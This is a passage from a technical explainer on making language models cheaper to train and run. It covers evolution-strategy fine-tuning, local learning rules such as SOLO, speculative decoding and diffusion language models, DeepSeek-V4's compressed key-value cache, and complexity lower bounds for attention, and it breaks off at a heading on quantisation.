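Evolution strategies still had room for improvement after EGGROLL. The original program scores each random direction twice, at +ε and −ε. Kaya and Hashemi score it once and compare its score with the average of the other copies, which frees half the evaluations for new directions. With the same training time, their version did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. On an eight-billion-weight model, it gained 14.1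 percentage points on grade-school mathematics.

Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with GRPO. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, on the same hardware in the same time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on the chip, compared with 64 for GRPO. However, the model was an RWKV, a recurrent design that needs no growing key-value cache, which leaves more memory for copies. On Qwen models, which are standard Transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

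### Pretraining an integer-only model

The most ambitious use of EGGROLL was to pretrain a language model from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues designed a small recurrent network that uses only integers and has six layers of width 256. Its only non-linearity comes from clipping values to the eight-bit range. Rounding and clipping leave backpropagation with few useful gradients, but an evolution strategy needs only the model's score.

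They trained the network to predict text one character at a time, using 16 sequences per step and populations from 2 to 1,048,576. Larger populations did much better, and a population of 2, which is equivalent to MeZO, did far worse than the rest. The best run reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct character a probability of about 1 in 11. A Transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58 bits, or about 1 in 12.

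The largest population took about 180 times as many chip-hours as the Transformer. The comparison also favors EGGROLL, because the Transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, and the two networks have different designs. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from random weights without any gradient, and that it can learn more from a fixed amount of text with extra computation. It gives no reason to think that evolution strategies could reduce the computation needed to pretrain an ordinary model. They would probably need even more computation for larger models, since this network is tiny and the noise grows with the number of weights.

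### Local learning rules

Research on local learning rules began partly as a question about the brain. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that many researchers doubt the brain uses backpropagation, mainly because backpropagation requires gradient information to travel across all the layers. The paper also lists practical advantages of local rules, which would reduce traffic between layers, let layers update in parallel, and possibly save energy on suitable hardware.

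The best-known proposals give each layer its own small problem. In Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022), each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the weights change to reduce the prediction errors. NoProp (2025) trains each layer separately to recover the correct label from a noisy version of it. All three have mostly been limited to small tasks such as image classification. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules that use only forward passes "have not reached language-model pretraining".

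The methods that have reached it are less radical. They cut the network into a few blocks and use backpropagation only within each block. Every block except the last has a temporary output layer, called a head, that predicts the next token, and the block learns from that head's loss. A chip that holds one block can update it without waiting for a gradient from later blocks.

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these cuts on models with 125 and 400 million weights, trained at the Chinchilla ratio. With their best design, the larger model's loss rose from 2.418 to 2.445 with two blocks and to 2.480 with four. The four-block increase of 0.062 is larger than the 0.043 reduction that Frans and colleagues got by replacing Adam with SOAP, although the models and data differ. The heads also added 48 per cent to the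 training arithmetic with four blocks, but each chip needed only about half as much memory.

The four blocks ended up with nearly the same loss, so the later ones barely improved on the first. Each block had learned to predict the next token as well as it could, but its training did little to make it prepare information for the blocks above. Full backpropagation does train early layers to prepare that information, because they learn from the final loss.

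Yin and colleagues restore some of this coordination without passing gradients between blocks. In their method, SOLO, every head converts its vectors into token scores using a copy of the final layer's matrix from the previous step. They pretrained models with 340 million to 2 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. They say no one had previously pretrained a billion-weight language model with local learning. At 2 billion weights, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 20.93 with backpropagation, 21.57 with two blocks and 22.21 with four. Average accuracy on six standard tests fell by less than one point. The relative gap in perplexity narrowed as the models grew, from 11.2 to 6.1 per cent with four blocks.

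SOLO's savings depend on the hardware. In the 2-billion-weight test, using four blocks reduced peak memory from 48.0 to 26.7 gigabytes per chip, but the system processed 26 per cent fewer tokens per second. On a much deeper model spread over eight chips, SOLO was up to 1.44 times as fast as a standard backpropagation schedule, because the freed memory let the chips process larger portions of each batch together. When Yin and colleagues limited the connection between two chips to one gigabit per second, SOLO slowed by 1.2 per cent and backpropagation by 51 per cent. Local learning therefore looks most useful for training over slow connections.

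More blocks would save more memory but need more heads. Yin and colleagues did not try eight blocks, which would have added 89 per cent to the computation per token on their smallest model. Their blocks still contain 6 or 12 layers trained by ordinary backpropagation, so SOLO shortens the backward pass without eliminating it. The largest run is also far from frontier scale. DeepSeek-V4 has 800 times as many weights and trained on 2,200 times as many tokens.

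## Speculative decoding and diffusion language models

Better training methods, with or without backpropagation, still leave the finished model producing text one token per pass. Two families of methods are designed to produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which preserves the main model's output. A diffusion language model fills in many positions at once, which can be much faster for a single user but changes what the model writes.

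### Why processors wait for memory

In the earlier example of a seven-billion-weight model, the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, waiting for weights from memory. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for many tokens. It could process about 330 tokens in one pass before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights.

Ordinary decoding can't use this spare capacity for a single user, because the model needs each token before it can predict the next. But if something else guesses the next few tokens, the model can compute its probabilities at all the guessed positions in one pass, as it does in training. That pass takes hardly any longer than producing one token.

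### The rejection rule

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how to use such guesses without changing the output distribution. Charlie Chen and colleagues published a similar method in 2023. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens one at a time. The software records q, the draft model's probabilities at each position.
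2. The large model, called the target, processes all k tokens in one pass, which gives its own probabilities, p, at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the software keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps all k tokens, it draws one more from the target's probabilities for the next position.

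The result is exact because a token x can appear in two ways, and their probabilities add up to p(x). First, the draft model can propose x and the software can keep it, which happens with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). Summing this over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, a, so the software rejects a proposal with probability 1 − a. Second, after a rejection, the software can draw x as the replacement. It draws each token in proportion to its shortfall, p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which equals max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The shortfalls also sum to 1 − a, so the probability that x appears as a replacement is exactly its shortfall.

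For example, suppose the target model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draft model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The software always keeps a drafted B or C, and keeps a drafted A five times in seven. Accepted drafts produce A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the acceptance rate is 0.8. In the other 0.2 of cases, the software picks B or C with equal probability, which raises their total probabilities to the target's 0.3 and 0.2.

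A poor draft model slows this method down but can't make the output worse. In practice, rounding errors can still change individual answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that this also happens without speculation. When they raised the number of requests processed together from 1 to 32 and changed nothing else, the average length of a model's answers without speculation fell from 737 to 674 tokens.

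*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that, for a given draft model and target model, no rejection-based method with an unbiased output can have fewer rejections than speculative decoding. Any further gain must therefore come from better drafts or drafts that take less compute. When the software samples at random, unpredictable text does not in itself cause rejections. A draft model with the same probabilities as the target would never have a token rejected, however evenly those probabilities were spread.

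### Tokens per pass

Each target pass produces one token for certain, a second if the software accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. If every drafted token has the same independent chance a of acceptance, the expected number of tokens is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a)

With an acceptance probability of a = 0.8 per token and a draft of k = 4 tokens, each pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average. Longer drafts add little, because an earlier rejection usually discards their later tokens. Drafting ten tokens raises the average to 4.6, and no draft length can raise it above 1/(1 − a), which is 5. Raising that limit to 10 would require halving the rejection rate, from 20% to 10%.

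Drafting also takes time. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by kc + 1. With c = 0.05, the 3.4 tokens become a speed-up of 2.8. Liu and colleagues found that small draft models can be slow for their size. A draft model with 0.6 billion weights took an estimated 37.5 per cent as long per pass as its eight-billion-weight target, despite having only about 7 per cent as many weights. For a target with 70 billion weights and a draft model with 1 billion, the figure was 12.5 per cent. On grade-school mathematics, the acceptance rate was 81 per cent for the smaller target and 75 per cent for the larger. With drafts of three tokens, the formula gives speed-ups of only 1.4 for the smaller target, despite its higher acceptance rate, and 2.0 for the larger.

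Speculative decoding saves time by doing more arithmetic. To produce 3.4 tokens, the target model has to process five positions, which takes 49 per cent more arithmetic per token even without counting the work of drafting. A chip serving one user has plenty of unused arithmetic capacity. If it can process 330 positions per pass before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, plain decoding reaches that limit at 330 simultaneous users, but checking five positions for each user reaches it at 66. With more than 66 users, each rejected token adds to the processing time.

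Measurements show the same decline. Liu and colleagues tested speculative decoding in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On grade-school mathematics, one drafting method made an eight-billion-weight Llama model 1.73 times as fast with one request at a time, but only 1.21 times as fast with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper decline for programming agents, where speculative decoding was over 2.5 times as fast as plain decoding with one request but slower with more than 32. The break-even point evidently depends on the task and the settings, but both studies found the largest gains when the chip had the most idle capacity.

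### Drafts from extra prediction heads

A separate draft model has to use the same vocabulary as the target model, and a suitable one doesn't always exist. Developers can instead attach small prediction heads to the target model, and these heads can reuse vectors the model has already computed. This idea predates speculative decoding in its present form. The survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) lists a 2018 system by Mitchell Stern and colleagues that used extra heads, with reported speed-ups of 1.7 to 3.0 times on a small translation model.

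*LK Losses* (2026) describes two newer designs. Medusa has a separate head for each future position, and all the heads work from the same vector, so no head's guess can depend on the others. EAGLE-3 uses a single small transformer layer that takes vectors from several depths of the target model as input and drafts one token after another. Each guess can depend on the last, but the steps have to run in sequence. Liu and colleagues found that drafting took 12 to 20 per cent of the total time for methods of this kind with one request, while *DART* (2026) reports 20 to 40 per cent on other models and hardware.

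In multi-token prediction, developers train an extra head together with the main model, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, so the model comes with its own drafter. Liu and colleagues measured how often drafted tokens were accepted when GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, answered difficult science questions. The acceptance rate was 0.92 for the first drafted token, 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third. These rates imply nearly three tokens per pass, but the speed-up was only 1.3 to 1.8 times. Liu and colleagues suggest that acceptance fell so quickly because the released model includes only one head, which was trained mainly to predict the first token and has to be reused for the other two.

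### Measured speed-ups

The highest published speed-ups come from favourable conditions. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a speed-up of up to 6.5 times for a single user, as reported by EAGLE-3's inventors. In *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026), EAGLE-3 produced more than six tokens per pass, but its average speed-ups on two models were only 1.9 and 2.4 times.

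EAGLE-3 can get more tokens accepted by drafting a tree of alternative continuations, 60 candidates in this test, but the target has to check all of them, which partly explains the gap between tokens accepted and time saved. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off with smaller trees on another eight-billion-weight model. Replacing a chain of three tokens with a tree of 21 raised the average accepted length from 2.25 to 2.92 tokens, but the share of drafted tokens that the target accepted fell from 41.5 to 9.5 per cent. The tree was slightly faster than the chain with one request, but slower than plain decoding on every task with 64.

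The baseline matters for speculative decoding, as it did for AdamW. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) notes that many papers run their tests in research libraries that lack the optimisations of production software. If such a library adds a delay to every pass, plain decoding incurs it for every token, while speculative decoding incurs it once for several tokens. Slow software can therefore make the speedup from speculative decoding look larger than it would be in real use.

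Liu and colleagues also estimated how much faster speculative decoding could get. One of the drafting methods they tested searches the earlier text for the latest few tokens and copies what followed them. This takes almost no time and works well for editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. They calculated the speed of an ideal system that always chose the better of copying and EAGLE at each position, and drafted exactly as many tokens as the target would accept. At best, it ran at 4.9 times the speed of plain decoding, and up to 2.2 times the speed of the best fixed strategy. No real system can predict these things perfectly, and better drafts would raise the limit, but the calculation suggests that much of the time is still spent checking tokens that the target then rejects.

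### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. During training, the program replaces a random share of the tokens in a passage with blanks or random tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a passage made entirely of blanks or random tokens and repairs it over several passes. In the simplest version, called masked diffusion, each pass fills some of the blanks, and the filled positions stay fixed.

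Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a diffusion language model that can revise tokens it has already chosen. The developers made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary language model that uses 3.8 billion of its weights for each token. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens. In each pass, the model produces a probability distribution for every position, and the software draws a token from each. The software ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, and keeps tokens, starting with the most certain, until their combined entropy exceeds a small budget. It then replaces the rest with new random tokens and runs the model again. The kept tokens can also change in later passes.

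The block is finished when the average entropy is very low and the most likely tokens are the same in two successive passes. This takes about 12 passes on average and at most 48. The model can't revise the block after that, and it stores the block's results in the key-value cache before starting the next one.

### Likely words in wrong pairs

Choosing tokens at the same time can cause errors because the software picks each one without taking the others into account. Suppose a sentence should name either New York or Los Angeles, with equal probability. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each for the second. If the software draws both words independently in one pass, it produces New York, New Angeles, Los York and Los Angeles equally often, so half the results are wrong.

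More training can't fix this, because the model's probabilities for each word are already correct. Each correct pair gets a probability of one quarter instead of one half, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example in which the model combines numbers from different valid sums into a false one.

A second pass solves the problem, because once the first word is "New", the model can confidently predict "York" as the second. DiffusionGemma's entropy budget leads to this second pass. The two words are too uncertain for the software to keep both at once, so it keeps one and leaves the other for the next pass. Parallel generation is therefore safe for tokens that the model predicts with high confidence or that don't depend on each other, and the number of passes needed depends on how many tokens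 meet neither condition.

### How many passes correct text needs

*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (2025) proves, for a simple statistical model of text, that masked diffusion makes few errors per sequence if it takes enough steps and has learned the probabilities accurately enough. But the proof uses so many steps that the software rarely fills two positions at once, which gives up most of the parallelism.

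Far fewer passes can be enough if the dependencies between words have a helpful structure. Suppose each word depends directly only on its two neighbours. Once the middle word of a passage is fixed, the two halves no longer affect each other, so the next pass can choose the middle word of each half, the pass after that the middle word of each quarter, and so on. If the model's probabilities are exact, ten passes fill 1,023 positions without error. This guarantee doesn't carry over to real language, which also has long-range dependencies, but *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) tests this kind of order and reports a good balance of speed and quality on web text, mathematics and programming. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (Baule, 2026) analyses text with the same neighbour-only dependencies and derives the exact error for any number of steps, including how it depends on the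 number of tokens revealed at each step.

*Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of passes parallel generation needs to stay within a given error. The bounds apply to every deterministic rule for choosing positions, including rules that adapt to the tokens already generated. For a text of n tokens, the minimum ranges from about log log n to a number proportional to n, depending on how the tokens depend on each other. For 1,000 tokens, that is anywhere from a handful of passes to on the order of a thousand. Nobody has established where ordinary language lies in this range, but existing methods do seem to use more passes than necessary. On two trained models, a schedule based on the theory gave better results in five passes than random selection did in eight.

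These bounds apply to reproducing a given distribution, and developers can avoid them by changing the distribution. A model that always answers "New York" can safely write both words in one pass, but it never answers "Los Angeles". DiffusionGemma probably gained some of its speed this way. A final stage of reinforcement learning deliberately made its predictions less uncertain, which raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. The same stage rewarded good answers, and scores on two hard tests rose by an average of 10 points.

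### Quality and speed against one-at-a-time models

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* allows an unusually direct comparison, because the fine-tuned weights can also generate text one token at a time. The scores in the table are percentages from the report. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The speeds are for a single user on one H100 chip, with multi-token prediction for Gemma 4.

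| | Gemma 4, thinking | Gemma 4, no thinking | DiffusionGemma, one at a time, thinking | DiffusionGemma, parallel, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 82.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
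| Average tokens per answer | 7,207 | 1,816 | 5,184 | 4,001 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

DiffusionGemma produces tokens nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 but scores lower on all four tests. Generating one token at a time with the same weights recovers 15 of the 19 points lost on competition mathematics, so parallel generation seems to cause most of that loss. It recovers only about 2 of the 8 points lost on programming, so fine-tuning probably did more harm there. These estimates of each cause's share are rough, because the one-at-a-time answers are also longer, and longer reasoning tends to help.

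DiffusionGemma's speed advantage is smaller at equal quality. With thinking turned off, Gemma 4 scores higher than DiffusionGemma on most of the four tests in the table and matches it on the rest, using fewer than half as many tokens. Based on average lengths and speeds, an answer takes Gemma 4 about 6 seconds in this mode and DiffusionGemma about 2.7 seconds, which makes DiffusionGemma roughly 2.2 times as fast.

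The advantage also depends on having few users. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions in each pass to produce about 20 tokens, or about 13 positions per token, compared with about 1.5 in the speculative decoding example. It had higher total throughput than Gemma 4 up to about 32 simultaneous users, and lower throughput beyond that. The developers had not yet tuned their software for large batches, so the crossover could move.

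Other models also trade quality for speed. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026) reports a diffusion model that runs 2.42 times as fast as its one-token-at-a-time baseline and keeps 98.7 per cent of the baseline's average score. It loses more quality at settings that make it over 3 times as fast. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the masked diffusion models closest in accuracy to ordinary models tend to use small blocks. One of them, openPangu-7B-Diffusion, scores best with blocks of four tokens and one token per pass, which means it no longer generates tokens in parallel.

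Diffusion models seem able to learn as much as ordinary ones. iLLaDA, an eight-billion-weight diffusion model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, averaged 63.9 points on eight tests before fine-tuning, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion tokens, averaged 63.3. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1, a gap that iLLaDA's developers attribute to Qwen2.5's additional reinforcement learning. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of model at equal training compute and found that models that generate one token at a time wrote the best text but were slow.

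### Diffusion models as drafters

A diffusion model can also draft tokens for an ordinary language model, which checks them and removes mismatched pairs. If the draft is "New Angeles", the ordinary model accepts "New", rejects "Angeles" and supplies "York". Choosing draft tokens independently reduces the number accepted but no longer affects the output.

A diffusion drafter can write the whole draft in one pass, so drafting time doesn't grow with the draft's length. With a = 0.8, k = 8 and c = 0.1, the expected number of tokens is 4.3. Drafting the tokens one at a time gives a speed-up of 2.4, and drafting them together gives 3.9 if the acceptance rate stays the same. The acceptance rate usually falls towards the end of the draft, because later tokens depend on earlier ones that the drafter hasn't yet chosen.

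*DFlash* (2026) reports that a drafter of this kind made Qwen3 models 4.9 times as fast on average when the target always picked the most likely token, and 4.1 times as fast with random sampling. EAGLE-3 was less than half as fast with the same number of candidates. These tests used a research library. In vLLM, *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) measured speedups of 2.59 times for an improved diffusion drafter and 1.48 times for EAGLE-3, after training both under the same conditions on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The diffusion drafter still had a clear lead, but the speedups were much smaller than in the DFlash tests, which also used different models and drafters.

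*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) uses a single model to draft tokens by diffusion and then check them in its one-token-at-a-time mode. The eight-billion-weight version produced six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B at comparable accuracy, and had four times the throughput on a newer NVIDIA chip. The two models have different weights, so this isn't a speed-up of an unchanged model. Busy services still have limited spare computing capacity for drafting and checking. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* finds that the best number of tokens to draft at once depends on both the target model and how many requests it is serving.

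## Attention memory and number precision

Speculative decoding lets a model read its weights once for several tokens, but it doesn't shrink the key-value cache, which can fill several chips per user when the text is long. Developers have cut the cache's size far more than they have cut the cost of training. DeepSeek reports that its newest model stores 437 times fewer bytes per token in the cache than its first model did.

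### The size of the cache

In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares the token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The layer outputs the weighted average of the values. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, the first token gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the others about 11 per cent each.

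The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. DeepSeek takes as its baseline a common design with eight sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number. In a model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro (the larger of the two V4 models), this design would need

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 61 ≈ 250,000 bytes per token

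The first 2 is for keys and values, and the second is for bytes. The cache would take up 25 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens and 250 gigabytes at a million. A chip that reads three terabytes per second would take about 8 milliseconds per output token to read the smaller cache and 83 milliseconds to read the larger one, if the larger one fit in its memory.

Attention also needs more arithmetic as the text gets longer, because it compares each token with all earlier ones. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

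### Sharing, compressing and selecting

The baseline already uses grouped-query attention, in which each head in an attention layer has its own queries but several heads share the same keys and values. If each of the 64 heads had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large, or two terabytes at a million tokens.

Developers can also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens, let several layers use one cache, or store each number in fewer bits. These savings multiply, so halving the number of entries, the number of layers that store them and the bits per number makes the cache eight times smaller.

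Sparse attention reads only the entries that seem relevant to the current token. This saves arithmetic and reading time but not storage, because an entry skipped for the current token may be relevant to a later one.

### Attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 combines compression with selection. About half the layers in V4-Pro use what DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention, which works as follows:

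1. The layer merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, the current four and the four before them, and the model learns how to set the weights. The entry serves as both key and value for all 128 heads.
2. A small "indexer" compares the new token with a shorter key for each entry, using four-bit numbers to save time.
3. The layer picks the 1,024 entries with the highest index scores and performs ordinary attention on them, along with uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens.

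At a million tokens there are 250,000 compressed entries, so the main attention step reads only about 0.4 per cent of them.

The other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention, which merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 at a million tokens. The model therefore alternates between reading a few parts of the text in detail and reading the whole text coarsely.

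The published settings are enough to estimate the cache's size. An entry takes 576 bytes, because 64 of its numbers use two bytes each and the other 448 use one each. The indexer's key adds 64 bytes. The entry and key take 640 bytes for four tokens, or 160 per token, in each of about 30 layers. The heavily compressed layers together add about 140 bytes per token. The total is about 4,900 bytes per token, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that the cache is about 2 per cent of the baseline.

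DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, was already much more efficient than the baseline. At a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 10 per cent of V3.2's cache and 27 per cent of its arithmetic per output token, even though it uses 49 billion weights per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion. For the smaller V4-Flash, the estimates are 7 per cent of the cache and 10 per cent of the arithmetic.

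### Attention in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

In V4.1-Flash, most of the additional saving comes from sharing between layers. The first two of its 40 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six. The first layer in each group builds a cache in which each entry covers two tokens, and the other five reuse both the cache and the selection of entries. The last 20 layers share one cache with an entry for every token, though some make their own selection from it.

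Only four layers therefore build a cache of the whole text. Each entry has 512 numbers at four bits each. With the scaling factors that four-bit numbers require and the indexer's key, it takes 356 bytes. Three caches with one entry per two tokens and one cache with an entry per token need

3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

which is exactly the figure DeepSeek reports. V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens per entry than V4 did and still has a much smaller cache.

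The table compares these designs, leaving out the small cache for the latest 128 tokens. The V4-Pro row uses the estimate above, and the V4-Flash row follows from DeepSeek's statement that V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much.

| Design | Bytes per token | At 100,000 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with 61 layers | 250,000 | 25 GB | 250 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 4,900 | 0.49 GB | 4.9 GB |
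| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.36 GB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 GB | 0.89 GB |

The shared cache for the last 20 layers also lets nearly all the tokens of a prompt skip the upper half of the network, because the model computes the cache from the output of layer 20. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion weights for each prompt token and 16 billion for each output token. This suits programming agents, which read far more text than they write.

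The upper layers still need their own entries for the latest 128 tokens. Computing these exactly would require running 2,560 tokens, 128 for each of the 20 layers, because each layer's window depends on the window of the layer below. DeepSeek runs only the last 128, so the entries are approximate.

In the upper half, only the first indexer scans the whole text. It selects up to 16,384 candidate positions, and the later indexers search just those. As a result, the arithmetic per output token rises by a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

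### The effect on quality

DeepSeek reports that the approximations do little harm to performance, but it gives no comparison in which only the attention changed. Before fine-tuning, V4-Pro scored 51.5 per cent on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, and V3.2 scored 40.2 per cent. But V4-Pro also has more than twice as many weights and was trained on different text, so these differences could explain the gain even if the compression lowered the score.

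The scores of V4.1-Flash hint that smaller caches may weaken a model's handling of long texts. It has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash, not counting its lookup tables, and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Before fine-tuning, it scored 12 points higher than V4-Flash on a test of factual knowledge and 10 points higher on a programming test, but on LongBench-V2, which tests understanding of long texts, it scored only 45.2 to V4-Flash's 44.7. Smaller caches could explain the small gain on LongBench-V2, but so could the choice of training text.

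Finding details in very long texts is a more direct test. According to DeepSeek, V4's accuracy on one such test, MRCR, is stable up to 128,000 tokens and drops visibly beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish how Claude's attention works, so Claude's higher score doesn't show what full attention would have achieved. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek found no systematic loss in its own tests but acknowledges that selection errors and approximate reconstruction could still hurt performance in cases it hasn't tested.

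### A lower bound on attention

Whether any algorithm can compute attention without comparing nearly all pairs of tokens depends on how large the scores can get. If every score s = q·k is close to zero, eˢ is nearly 1 + s. The sum of e^(q·k)v over all tokens is then nearly the sum of the values v plus the query q times a fixed table, which is the sum of the products of each token's key k and value v. The software can compute both sums once and reuse them for every query, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that the same is possible whenever a polynomial replaces the exponential.

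This shortcut fails when scores are large. For one token to get as much weight as a million others together, its score must be higher than theirs by ln 1,000,000, or about 14. When s is 14, 1 + s is only 15, while eˢ is over a million. The hard cases therefore begin at about the scores that let attention pick out a single token from a long text, and much of attention's usefulness comes from this ability.

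In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that the time needed to compute attention accurately rises abruptly as the entries of the queries and keys get larger. They considered texts of n tokens with vectors whose length grows in proportion to log n. If the entries grow more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can compute attention very accurately in nearly linear time. Once the entries reach a large enough multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can guarantee high accuracy in time n^(2−q), for any fixed q above zero.

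The proof relies on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm for checking whether a logical formula can be true is much faster in the worst case than trying every combination of values for its variables. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) describes it as a strengthening of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is also unproven.

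Alman and Song's result ruled out only extreme accuracy. It left open a fast algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which is 10^(−300) for a thousand tokens, and language models tolerate much larger errors. But *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) shows that accepting a larger error doesn't help if the guarantee has to cover every input. When all the values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Under the hypothesis Alman and Song used, no algorithm much faster than quadratic can guarantee even 0.49.

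Haverbeck and colleagues' proof uses attention to search for similar strings. Finding a nearly closest pair between two lists of n binary strings takes about n² comparisons under the hypothesis. They turn one list into queries and the other into keys with a value of 1, then add dummy keys with a value of 0. They scale the scores so that a single string within a chosen distance outweighs all the dummies, while all the more distant strings together contribute almost nothing. The output is then close to 1 if a query has a near match and close to 0 if it doesn't, so even a crude approximation is enough to distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test with different distances finds a nearly closest pair, so fast approximate attention would make the search fast too.

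Two further results apply to decoding. Even after spending any polynomial amount of time organising the cache, an algorithm can't answer each new query in much less than linear time with a useful guarantee. It also can't reliably perform the task of DeepSeek's indexer that quickly. The indexer has to find a small set of entries that holds a fixed share of the attention, and the limit applies even when a single entry is certain to hold that much.

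### How models get around the bound

DeepSeek's models are consistent with these theorems. The indexer in V4 still scans every compressed entry, so its work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, though with a much smaller constant factor. Like the lower bounds for optimisers, the theorems limit the exponent but not the constant factor.

The theorems also concern worst-case inputs. Ordinary text has structure that an algorithm can exploit, such as neighbouring tokens that share a topic, and Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that fast methods must rely on such structure. A model also doesn't have to approximate full attention. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of training, so it could learn to place information where its indexers would find it.

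Such a model doesn't guarantee that each layer can read every earlier passage. If the indexer in one of V4's sparse layers misses a passage, that layer can't read it unless it is among the latest 128 tokens. Another sparse layer may select the passage, but the heavily compressed layers have only a coarse summary of it, averaged over 128 tokens. A question that depends on several thousand scattered details is also harder than one that depends on a single detail, because each sparse layer reads at most 1,024 compressed entries for each token. Average scores on standard tests may not reveal such failures.

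The bounds apply to computation time and don't limit memory. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or just over two bytes, are enough to record which token occurred. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, about 420 times as much. A program could keep only the text and recompute all the keys and values for every new token, so the cache is far larger than the minimum memory required, but recomputing would take an enormous amount of arithmetic. It is unknown how small the cache can get without much extra computation or loss of quality.

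### How quantisation works

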